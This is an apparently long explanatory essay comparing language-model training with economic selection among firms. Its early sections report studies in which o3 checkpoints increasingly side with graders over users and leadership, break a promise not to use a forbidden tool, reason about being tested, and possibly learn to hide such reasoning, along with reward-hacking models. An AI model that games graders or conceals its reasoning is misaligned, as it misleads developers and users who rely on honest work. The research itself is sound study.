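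The comparison with natural selection has a different weakness. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success that evolution could turn into a motive. A language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it is more likely to end up aiming at its training target than human evolution would suggest. That would be good if the target were exactly what the developers want, but not if it is whatever an imperfect grader approves.

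### Changing what a model expects the grader to reward

If one bakery bakes 100 loaves by calculation and another does so out of habit, a change in the price of flour can distinguish them, because only the first takes the price into account. Højmark and colleagues test models in a similar way, by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model acts on such beliefs, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

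The researchers train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, which describe the grader's preferences as established fact. Simply telling the model those preferences would not work as well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one version, the documents say that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in program code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy of the model is trained on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents describe how an AI behaves, so the model can't just copy its behavior from them.

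The opposing party is necessary because of a problem that appeared in early trials. When the documents mentioned only one party's preference, models concluded that everyone else shared it. A model that then followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users. With the two parties in conflict, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party does not}) - R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

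where $R$ is the rate at which the model's code has the feature $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

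They then tested four versions of the model saved at different points in the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gaps among the other three changed much less. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

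A further test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership insists on honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
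|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead. On that scale the difference grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents that made a difference were those in which the grader rewards honesty. This is what one would expect if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

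Redwood's two reward-hacking models provided another check, because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them. On one of the coding features, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model had learned a weaker tendency to seek reward. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

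This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that do what they expect to score well, even against their developers' wishes. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the measure compares only the parties that the researchers thought to include. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, because the definition includes models that want approval only as a means. The closest thing to his test is a transcript that the researchers picked by hand. In it, a user asks for an odd number, stray text shows a grader that rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user.

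### What the models write about graders

Reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer might seem a simpler way to find out what they want. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks such reasoning through part of the same o3 run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common during training, even in tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no tasks of that kind.

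Successful reward hacking remained very rare over this part of the run. So attention to graders can grow even when cheating rarely earns reward, perhaps because working out what a task requires also helps in solving it honestly.

The written reasoning is a poor guide to motive, however. In one test, the model considered more possible sources of reward as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. In another, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the late checkpoint and the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the later training changed the model's reasons or only taught it not to write them down. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports long chains of guesses about what "they" would want the model to think, which can be interpreted in almost any way.

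Researchers can also look for signs of grader awareness inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such signs appeared in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The suppression result is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake.

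### Whether more training narrows the gap

Stronger selection removes behaviour that earns less reward, so it should make reward a better guide to what a model does on its training tasks. Its effect on what we can infer about the model's aims is less certain. In the calculation above, ten rounds of selection made the intended motive rare but did not change the ratio of the two motives that earned the same reward. More training would identify the aim only if one of those two had some further advantage.

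*Physics of RL* (2026) proposes that reward-seeking has such an advantage because it is useful on every task, while a narrow habit is useful on only one. In the essay's mathematical toy model, a network can approach each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a local skill. Both approaches improve with practice, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar ones. The share of reward-seeking changes roughly as in the replicator equation.

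A stripped-down version shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose that reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent and succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the local skill. Under the ordinary gradient, with a separate score for each approach, its share $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,a(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the remaining advantage. Rising from 1 to 50 per cent took 54 units of time with an advantage of 1, so the advantage has to add up to 54 over the whole of training. Here it starts at 0.1 and shrinks by about 10 per cent per unit of time as the local skill catches up, which adds up to only 0.1/0.1 = 1. On a single task, reward-seeking would remain rare.

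Suppose the network trains on many tasks at once, and every gain for reward-seeking carries over fully to all of them, while each local skill helps only with its own task. The advantages of reward-seeking then add up across tasks, and 54 tasks are enough to bring it to 50 per cent. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it needs about 506 tasks. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start therefore requires a little over nine times as many tasks, which gives nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* finds a similar line in its simulations.

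The result depends on reward-seeking having some advantage at the start, or being faster to learn, and on its carrying over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another reader objected that reasoning about the grader may be extra work if the model needs the local skill anyway. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments in which researchers would set the advantages themselves. The o3 results fit the essay's prediction, but one run can't show that the variety of tasks caused them.

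More training can also entrench an accident. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that tries a reward hack early on, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. Each update depends on how earlier updates changed the model, so its final motives result from a long chain of causes that a single causal graph cannot capture. They accept that their causal model would be of little use if much of training works like this.

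Their model also leaves out reflection, as a comment on the essay pointed out. A follow-up in May 2026 accepted this point and allowed that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the main cause of what AI systems want. People have long revised their aims by thinking and talking about them, and much of what they now want has little to do with what helped their distant ancestors survive. An AI system that could revise its aims in this way might keep earning the highest reward in training while its reasons for doing so changed.

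## Competition: rivals change a market, but seldom change a training reward

A bakery's earnings depend on the other bakeries in town as well as on its own bread. When a rival opens across the street, some customers switch to it. If the two bakeries together bake more than the town will buy at the old price, bread becomes cheaper, and flour may become more expensive because both are bidding for it. A bakery also needs more profit to outgrow a more profitable rival. Making 4 thousand a month is enough if the rival makes 2 thousand, but not if the rival makes 6 thousand and spends it on new ovens. If the older bakery keeps losing money, it closes.

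Rivals affect an answer much less in training. When a model is learning to solve 17 × 6, the checking program gives 102 a reward of 1 whether the model gives that answer once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. Other answers can take probability away from 102, because the probabilities add up to one, and they affect the average that its reward has to exceed, but they don't change the reward for 102. Friedman's argument would fit a market in which firms could not affect each other's prices far better than it fits a real one.

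### Profit maximisers at changing prices

Blume and Easley examined Friedman's claim in a model with workers and capitalists. Workers sell an input, such as labour, and spend what they earn. Each capitalist owns one firm, which buys the input today and sells its output tomorrow. Nobody can borrow, so a firm can buy inputs only with money its owner has kept from past sales. Each firm follows a rule for choosing what to make with this money, such as making whatever earns the most profit.

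In this model, a profit-maximising firm drives out a firm that keeps earning a lower return, provided that the two owners are equally patient and the weaker firm does not become more profitable per pound as it grows. Patience matters because it determines how much an owner reinvests. Suppose one bakery turns every £100 into £110 but its owner reinvests only 90 per cent of the takings, while another turns £100 into £106 and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. The more profitable bakery shrinks by 1 per cent a year and the other grows by 0.7 per cent. Rivals also can't drive out the only maker of a product, because the product's price rises without limit as it becomes scarce.

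So Friedman was right about which firms survive, at least here. But growing firms change prices, and prices determine which firms grow next. We therefore can't conclude from this, as economists usually want to, that the market settles into the textbook equilibrium, with capital where it is most useful.

Blume and Easley show this with two profit-maximising firms that make the same two goods, say bread and butter. From one unit of input, firm A makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and firm B makes 0.001 of bread and 1 of butter. Relative prices depend on how much of each good reaches the market:

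$$\frac{p_{\text{bread}}}{p_{\text{butter}}} = \left(\frac{\text{bread}}{\text{butter}}\right)^{\rho-1}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how willing customers are to replace one good with the other, and it is low when they want the two together. At $\rho = -2$, 10 per cent more bread for each unit of butter lowers the price of bread relative to butter by a quarter.

If $\rho$ is above −1.49, the firms' shares of capital settle at the equilibrium. At $\rho = -2$, firm A's share keeps jumping between about 79 and 36 per cent instead of settling at its equilibrium of about 54 per cent. At 79 per cent there is so much bread that its price collapses, and firm A's share falls by more than half. Bread is then scarce, so the share more than doubles and the cycle starts again. At still lower values of $\rho$, the share can move chaotically.

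With four firms, these cycles can eliminate the efficient ones. In this example, firm B makes 0.05 units of bread along with its butter, firm C makes 0.9 units of bread and 0.15 of butter, and firm D makes 0.3 of bread and 0.7 of butter. An efficient market would include neither C nor D, because A and B could make more of both goods from the same input. If A received 90 per cent of C's input and B received 10 per cent, they would make 0.905 units of bread and 0.19 of butter. Splitting D's input 30 to 70 between A and B would also yield more of both goods than D makes. But when $\rho$ is below about −7.6, A and B die out and only C and D survive.

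This is probably because C and D each make a more varied mix, so price swings hurt them less. A firm that doubles its capital and then loses 60 per cent of it has less than it began with, however good its technology. Blume and Easley note that if A and B merged, the joint firm could divide its money sensibly and would drive out C and D. But an entrepreneur who brings A's technology into a market of C and D can lose everything, even after starting with a third of all the capital.

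Investors might correct such mistakes by moving their money to the best firms. In Blume and Easley's model with an investment market, badly run firms never receive any money if every investor forecasts prices correctly, which leaves none for selection to remove. If forecasts differ, selection acts on the investors, and it doesn't reliably favour the sensible ones.

In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a sensible investor always expects the equilibrium prices. Another investor puts 87.5 per cent of all savings into A's technology and the rest into a wasteful one that produces only 80 per cent as much as B's. The sensible investor ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than 99.94 per cent of it. Otherwise the wasteful investor keeps roughly 29 to 62 per cent, and the wasteful firm stays in business. The sensible investor's forecasts would be right if everyone shared them,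 but the wasteful investor's choices keep moving prices away from those forecasts. Blume and Easley chose the investment rule that produces this result, and they mention that other rules let the sensible investor win from any starting share. The example shows that investors don't always eliminate bad firms, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

### When success depends on what is common

Nelson and Winter warned, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, that the ranking of rules by profitability may change with market conditions. Firms help create those conditions, so a rule that works best while few firms follow it can work poorly once many do. Biologists call this frequency dependence. In the replicator equation, each growth rate $f_i$ then depends on the shares of all the firms.

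Suppose that a town's white-bread bakeries always grow by 4 per cent a year. Rye bakeries grow by 10 per cent a year when they are very rare, but rye becomes less profitable as more of them open, so their growth rate is $0.10 - 0.20s$, where $s$ is their share of the bakeries' capital. Rye's share rises until it reaches 30 per cent, then stays there because both kinds grow by 4 per cent a year. The first rye bakery's growth is therefore a poor guide to whether rye will take over the town, even if nothing changes except the number of rye bakeries.

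The average growth rate rises from 4 per cent to 4.45 per cent as rye's share grows to 15 per cent, then falls back to 4 per cent while rye continues to gain share. If growth rates had been constant, selection could only have raised the average, as the Price equation implied for the three bakeries with fixed growth factors.

### A reward that stays the same

According to the abstract of Blume and Easley's working paper, profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones would shrink if the economic environment were held constant. Developers can hold a model's training environment constant by keeping the same data and the same checker. In pretraining, if the next word in the text is "Paris", it stays "Paris" however many other models or answers get it right. GRPO compares answers within a group, but the environment still stays constant as long as each reward depends on one answer alone.

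An answer's advantage over the average still shrinks as it spreads. When the model gives 102 one time in five, that answer is 0.8 above the average, but when it gives 102 nine times in ten, the advantage is only 0.1. In this respect, common answers raise the standard as successful bakeries do. But the ranking of the answers never changes, so someone who knows the rewards before training can say which answers will be better afterwards.

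A fixed loss also rules out the cycles in the bread and butter market. If the weights $\theta$ move in very small steps along the exact gradient, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the loss falls until the gradient is zero. The weights cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier position would mean returning to a higher loss. Real training uses larger steps and noisy estimates of the gradient, so the loss can fluctuate and occasionally jump, but no competing firm's decisions keep driving the weights through a cycle.

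A fixed loss does not solve the problem of Alchian's grasshopper, however. Take a network with a single weight and the loss

$$L(\theta) = (\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta + 0.31$$

This curve has two valleys. The bottom of the deeper one is near $\theta = -1.04$, where the loss is below 0.01. The bottom of the other is near 0.96, where the loss is about 0.60. Gradient descent from $\theta = 0.5$ settles in the shallower valley, even though the loss function stays fixed and the loss never rises along the way. A fixed loss function therefore guarantees only that training goes downhill, not that it reaches the lowest point. A large network has many more directions in which to escape, so such traps are less of a worry than this one-weight example suggests.

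### Rewards that change with the learner

Some kinds of training lack this stability. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. An opening that wins today may lose next week because the copies have learned how to answer it. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the average reward of the two sides is zero in every game, whether they are beginners or stronger than any human. Developers can't tell from this average whether the program is improving, so they have to test it against fixed opponents.

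Garrido-Merchán explains that treating other players as part of the environment is correct only while they are frozen, not while they are learning. When developers freeze the opponent for a thousand steps and then replace it with a newer copy, the reward stays fixed within each stage and changes when the next one begins. If both sides learn at once, their strategies may cycle, as those of the two rock-paper-scissors players did.

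Learners can also settle on a poor outcome together. Suppose two programs exchange data in either an old format or a new one. Each gets a reward of 4 if both choose the new format, but a program that chooses it alone gets nothing. A program that chooses the old format gets 3 whatever the other does. If the other program is equally likely to choose either format, the new format gives an average reward of 2 and the old one gives 3. Garrido-Merchán lists, among the known failures of independent learning, the tendency of noisy learners to settle on the safer of two such outcomes even when the other gives a higher reward.

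Russell and colleagues analyse a population of agents that learn by policy gradient whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get a reward of $b$ each, and two defectors get a smaller reward, $c$. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets $b + c$ and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore always gives an agent $c$ more in the current round. Whether agents meet random partners or always keep the same one, the population learns to defect. Everyone's reward falls from near $b$ to $c$, even though each agent has followed the gradient of its own reward.

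This can change if a pair stays together only when both partners cooperated. Over two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(x) - 2c$$

where $x$ is an agent's probability of cooperating and the variance is taken across the population. Let $b$ be 20 and $c$ be 1. If half the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16 and cooperating is worth 1.2 more than defecting. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating is worth 2 less. The payoffs, the matching rule and the average level of cooperation are the same in both populations. Only the variety among the agents differs, because it is what makes a good partner worth keeping. Since the variance of a probability can't exceed a quarter, $b$ has to be more than eight times $c$ for this to work in two rounds, though longer games require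 less.

For language models, the reward can change when developers update the reward model. A fixed reward model that scores long answers too highly will keep doing so however common they become. If developers collect new human judgements on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model, people compare the long answers that training has made common and mark them down. The reward for long answers then falls because they have spread, much as the profit on rye bread did. A forecast based on the original reward model would miss this reversal. The reward responds only as often as developers update the reward model, so it may stay fixed for long stretches.

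Even with a fixed checker, which of a model's actions gets more reward can also depend on the rest of its policy. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and an agent can either answer at once and be right half the time, or look up a formula first for a penalty of 0.1. If it uses the formula correctly with probability $q$, looking it up gives an average reward of $q - 0.1$, which is better than answering at once only when $q$ is above 0.6. An agent that still uses formulas badly learns to look them up less often. It then gets less practice at using them, and may stop looking them up before it becomes accurate enough to benefit.

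Unlike a market, the agent's policy as a whole still has a single average reward, and small steps along the exact gradient raise it. In Blume and Easley's market, each firm has its own profit, and one firm's growth can reduce another's. A single policy can get stuck because its parts do not yet work well together, but it has no rival owners whose gains reduce its reward.

### What remains of competition inside one network

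Answers compete for probability, but the losing answers always keep some. If the score for 92 falls to 10 below the score for 102, the model will still give 92 about once in 22,000 attempts. The probability of 92 can grow again if the checking program changes, whereas a bakery with no capital cannot grow. Most rare answers will go unsampled for a long time, but the network does not have to learn them from scratch.

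Competition among computations inside the network is harder to see. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and is roughly a cognitive pattern that someone has traced in the weights. Unlike answers, circuits can compete over the size of the weights and the remaining error.

Competition over weight size explains a puzzle called grokking. A small network first gets every training example right while doing badly on new ones, and much later, with no new data, it suddenly does well on those too. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this in small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The networks learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 20 makes 7. The training loss included a charge for large weights, known as weight decay:

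$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights, which works a little like rent. Of two circuits that favour the right answers equally strongly, the one with smaller weights is more efficient.

In this account, one circuit memorises the training examples and another computes the sums. The memorising circuit forms first, but it needs larger weights for every example it stores, while the computing circuit can handle new examples without larger weights. Once the training set is big enough, the computing circuit is more efficient, so gradient descent gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising circuit, and accuracy on new sums rises.

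Varma and colleagues used this account to predict behaviour that nobody had reported. If a network has learned to compute sums and then continues training on a small part of the same data, memorising should become the more efficient solution again. Accuracy on new sums did fall, from 100 per cent to nearly zero, once the remaining set was smaller than a critical size, and the strength of weight decay made no difference to the final level. They call this ungrokking. Near the critical size the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and at least 6 of 200 training runs ended with middling accuracy on new sums, 83 per cent in one case.

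This is good evidence because the predictions came before the experiments, though the networks were tiny. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, only more slowly, which Varma and colleagues accept as a gap in their explanation. Ungrokking shows that training can replace a computation that has never made a mistake on the training data. That computation handled the remaining sums as easily as before, but memorizing them took smaller weights because there were fewer of them.

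Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found something closer to firms leaving a market. Their network of 1,000 neurons received 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them without being told which three. While the network did well only on its training examples, much of it was active. When it began to generalise, the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly and those of the others shrank towards zero. Of five runs, three ended with six neurons controlling the answers and two ended with eight.

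A reviewer of the paper showed that four neurons would have been enough, but none of the runs found that solution. The loss penalized large weights, not the number of neurons, so the four-neuron solution may not have had a lower loss. That weakens the comparison with Friedman's claim, even though selection produced a good network and missed a smaller one. The runs clearly show only that training failed to find the simplest network.

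Circuits also compete for the remaining error. In the toy model, one step raised the score for "Paris" by 0.5 when its probability was 50 per cent. If one circuit has already raised the probability to 99 per cent, the step adds only 0.01, so the example does very little to strengthen a second circuit that would also have predicted "Paris". The second circuit's progress therefore depends on how well the first already predicts the answer, even though the loss function has not changed.

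Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate the size of this effect in a simplified transformer. One circuit memorises that "Alan" usually comes before "Turing". Another, called an induction head, looks for an earlier "Alan" in the text and copies the word that followed it, so it also works in an article about the mathematician Alan Baker. The memorising circuit is simpler and forms first. After that, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

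$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare words, for which there is nothing to memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of common words that have an unusual successor in the text. If both are 10 per cent, the factor is 0.19. The memorising circuit has in effect taken 81 per cent of the induction head's customers. Musat and colleagues also prove that when the relevant pair of words appears several times in a long text, the induction head's gradient grows in proportion to the number of appearances.

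The theorem assumes artificial data and a transformer without some of its usual parts. But it identifies a kind of frequency dependence that could never be seen in the reward for individual answers. Even though a fixed loss gives each answer a fixed value, the value of a circuit still depends on which other circuits exist.

Equally good circuits can also compete. A three-layer transformer can build its induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial weights and found sharp boundaries between the regions where different versions won. The winner was not always the circuit whose parts started strongest. The version in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need part of the version in layers 2 and 3 to start strong, perhaps because that circuit suppressed the version in layers 1 and 3. Knowing the loss would not help predict which version a network learns.

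### Circuits that help their rivals

Firms sometimes compete and cooperate at the same time, as film studios did when they fought over actors but agreed on industry standards. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a similar relation between two strategies in a two-layer transformer. The model saw two labeled pictures of handwritten characters and then had to label a third picture, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. There were 12,800 characters, and each kept the same label throughout training.

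The model could solve this by finding the matching picture and copying its label. It could also remember which label belonged to the character, find that label among the two shown, and copy it. To find out which strategy the model was using, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that matching would give the new label and memory would give the old one. Matching dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which memory dominated.

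The two strategies used almost the same second layer, which copied a label to the output. They needed the first layer for different purposes, so they competed there. When the researchers gave the model the final version of the second layer at earlier points in training, it still changed strategy in the same way. When they froze the first layer, the change stopped.

Sharing the second layer also helped matching, the strategy that eventually lost. A model trained from scratch on data that only matching could solve learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a finished run in which memory had won. A second layer from a run where only the memory strategy worked also helped, but only if it came from roughly 10 to 32 million sequences into that run. When the layer came from after the memory strategy had fully formed, matching never appeared.

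Singh and colleagues reproduce this rise and fall with a toy loss, which one can write as

$$L = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

$L_1$ is the error of the matching strategy, which depends on three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. $L_2$ is the error of the memory strategy, which depends on $d$, $b$ and $c$. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, so progress on either helps the other. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, because both need the first layer. Because $\mu$ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero, but $d$ is a longer list and takes longer to learn. Matching therefore rises first and later disappears.

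The toy loss suggested that matching would persist if it were as accurate as memory. The researchers therefore trained the model on sequences in which the matching picture was identical to the one it had to label. Matching then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. So the losing strategy had still been useful, and a slight change to the data was enough to preserve it.

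Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, distinguish how quickly a circuit forms from how well it finally performs. They trained a small transformer on sequences from $K$ random processes, each with its own probabilities of moving between ten states. The network could memorise the processes and recognise which one had produced the current sequence, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for unfamiliar processes. It memorised when $K was small. When $K$ passed a first threshold, the general circuit formed before the memorising one, but the memorising circuit could still replace it later. Above a second threshold, there were too many processes for the network to store reliably, and the general circuit persisted.

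Between the two thresholds, the general circuit lasted for a time that grew roughly as $1/(K_2 - K)^2$, where $K_2$ is the second threshold. When $K$ was close to $K_2$, the circuit could look permanent, and someone who examined the network before it disappeared would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where training was heading. Firms in slow markets are hard to judge for the same reason, but researchers can rerun training with a different $K$ and watch the order change.

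Most of this evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks, but *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies the Pythia language models, whose developers released versions from many stages of training. On one task, the models did worse than chance within the first 3,000 steps and recovered soon afterwards, a dip that did not show in the overall loss. The paper tests whether the dip reflects a temporary imbalance between computations that develop at different times, and concludes that a mature circuit can hide an earlier arrangement with different effects.

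Developers can also add competition on purpose. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) changes the loss so that parts of an image-recognition network compete for use and for neurons. The parts came to specialise in different groups of images, and the network kept its accuracy. The paper divides only a few layers into modules, so it doesn't show whether whole chains of computation would organise in this way.

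### Learning systems built as markets

Some researchers have built learning systems in which parts of the program buy and sell. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary reinforcement learning to a command economy, because one central objective determines all the credit. A market has to distribute credit through payments between the parts, which is hard when a reward arrives only at the end of a long series of actions and depends on some of the early ones.

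John Holland's bucket brigade, from 1985, was an early solution. At every step, simple agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, then changes the situation and collects the next winner's bid. An agent that creates a promising situation therefore earns money even if the final reward is many steps away. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from 1996, added new agents and removed those that ran out of money, so it had the entry and bankruptcy that ordinary training lacks. Baum also observed that an agent should ideally bid the total future reward it expects if it acts now. Chang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had proved that the bidding rules in these systems lead to the best overall behaviour.

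Their own system uses a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an ordinary auction, bidders gain by offering less than the item is worth to them. In a Vickrey auction, an honest bid is always at least as good as any other, since the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. An agent that acts at time $t$ gains

$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\,b_{t+1} - b'_t$$

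where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives immediately, $b_{t+1}$ is the highest bid at the next step, $b'_t$ is the second-highest bid at this one, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Suppose one agent mixes dough, a second bakes it and a third sells the bread for 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The seller will bid up to 10 for the bread. The baking agent can therefore expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 and will bid up to 9 for the dough, so the mixing agent can expect 8.1. An agent that would burn the dough can expect nothing, because nobody bids for burnt dough, so it loses the auction for the dough to the baking agent. The agents arrive at these bids without any central calculation of how much each one contributed.

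In a chain of sales under the Vickrey rule, the previous agent receives the highest bid, but the winner pays only the second-highest. An agent without close competition can therefore bid far too much without paying more, creating a bubble in which the previous step looks more valuable than it is. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues give every agent a clone with the same abilities. The clone bids nearly as much, so the winner pays about what it bid. They prove that with clones, honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing only its own bids, and that these bids produce the best overall behaviour.

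In a test with a row of six positions and a reward of 0.8 only at the far end, the versions without clones failed to find the best route. In versions where the amounts paid and received didn't have to match, the agent for moving left could even outbid the one for moving right. The version that learned fastest had clones and made the amounts match, and it pays the previous agent the second-highest bid instead of the highest.

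The researchers then gave the market three ready-made skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue one. It learned to open the door and go to the green goal. When the reward moved to the blue goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills. Fewer of the market's weights changed, and they changed less. This fits the idea that local payments leave unrelated skills unchanged, though Chang and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. In another test, agents moved and rotated images of digits until a fixed program could recognise them, and succeeded about 93 per cent of the time.

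A market of this kind can still settle on the wrong agent. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids nothing. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has any reason to change its bid. Clones make this less likely because they make wild bids expensive, but the proof shows only that a good equilibrium exists, not that learning will reach it.

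This system also does not reproduce the selection that removes firms. The agents have no budgets and none can go broke, and PPO, an ordinary policy gradient method, trains the network that sets each agent's bids. But each agent's earnings depend on the other agents' bids, so its reward changes as the others learn, while the reward for the whole system stays fixed.

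## When the environment changes after training

A fixed reward makes training more predictable than a market, but people mostly use a model after training has ended, on questions its developers never saw. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in later use. Markets go through such shifts too, but they continue to select firms at the new prices, while a trained model's weights usually stay the same.

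### After the petrol moves

Alchian's economist can make a new forecast as soon as he learns which road now has the petrol. He can do the same for firms, as in Alchian's forecast about wages and labour. Suppose a rise in the price of flour cuts the best output for a bakery from 100 loaves a day to 80. One bakery has always baked 85 and has lost market share for years because of it, but now it starts to outgrow its rivals. Anyone who had used past growth to predict the likely winner would have chosen the wrong bakery.

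Firms also adapt, often by copying whatever has worked for others. Copying stops helping when conditions change, and a firm's survival can then depend on dropping the old rule in time. Alchian remarked that people who break the rules are called innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. After that, how well an answer works in use no longer changes the probability that the model will give it. The closest market equivalent would be a town where bakeries could neither grow nor close, so the one baking 100 loaves would keep baking 100 whatever flour cost.

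A frozen model can still adapt within a conversation, because its next words depend on the text so far. The small models that learned to try the hammer after the key had failed twice switched tools during a game while their weights stayed the same. But training had fixed their rule for adapting, which suited locks that change 5 per cent of the time. If locks began to change half the time, switching after one failure might be better, but a frozen model could easily try the key again. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so unless the model can keep notes, it has to adapt all over again.

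If developers resume training, selection resumes too, and it can favour answers it previously selected against, since these keep a little probability. In that respect the network resembles the travellers who are still sitting in their cars. What it can recover depends on which behaviours it still contains and how they are connected.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which success on some questions is tied to failure on others. Their basic experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and easy multiple-choice questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers taught the model to imitate two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Every response starts with the policy's name, so the researchers can tell which one is active.

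The researchers took 375 questions and wrote four responses to each, one for every combination of policy and label. After training on these 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name.

The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about what the original Gemma scored. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to 0, because Alice refuses to answer questions with that label. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers rewarded answers under label B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to 0.

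Alice's share doubled, so accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled too, but it didn't. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the mismatch to scoring only the model's most probable response, which magnifies any small initial imbalance between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs that sampled responses at random, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The result survived several changes to the experiment. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent.

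| Version | Where training gave rewards | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, basic experiment | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38 → 79 | 39 → 0 |
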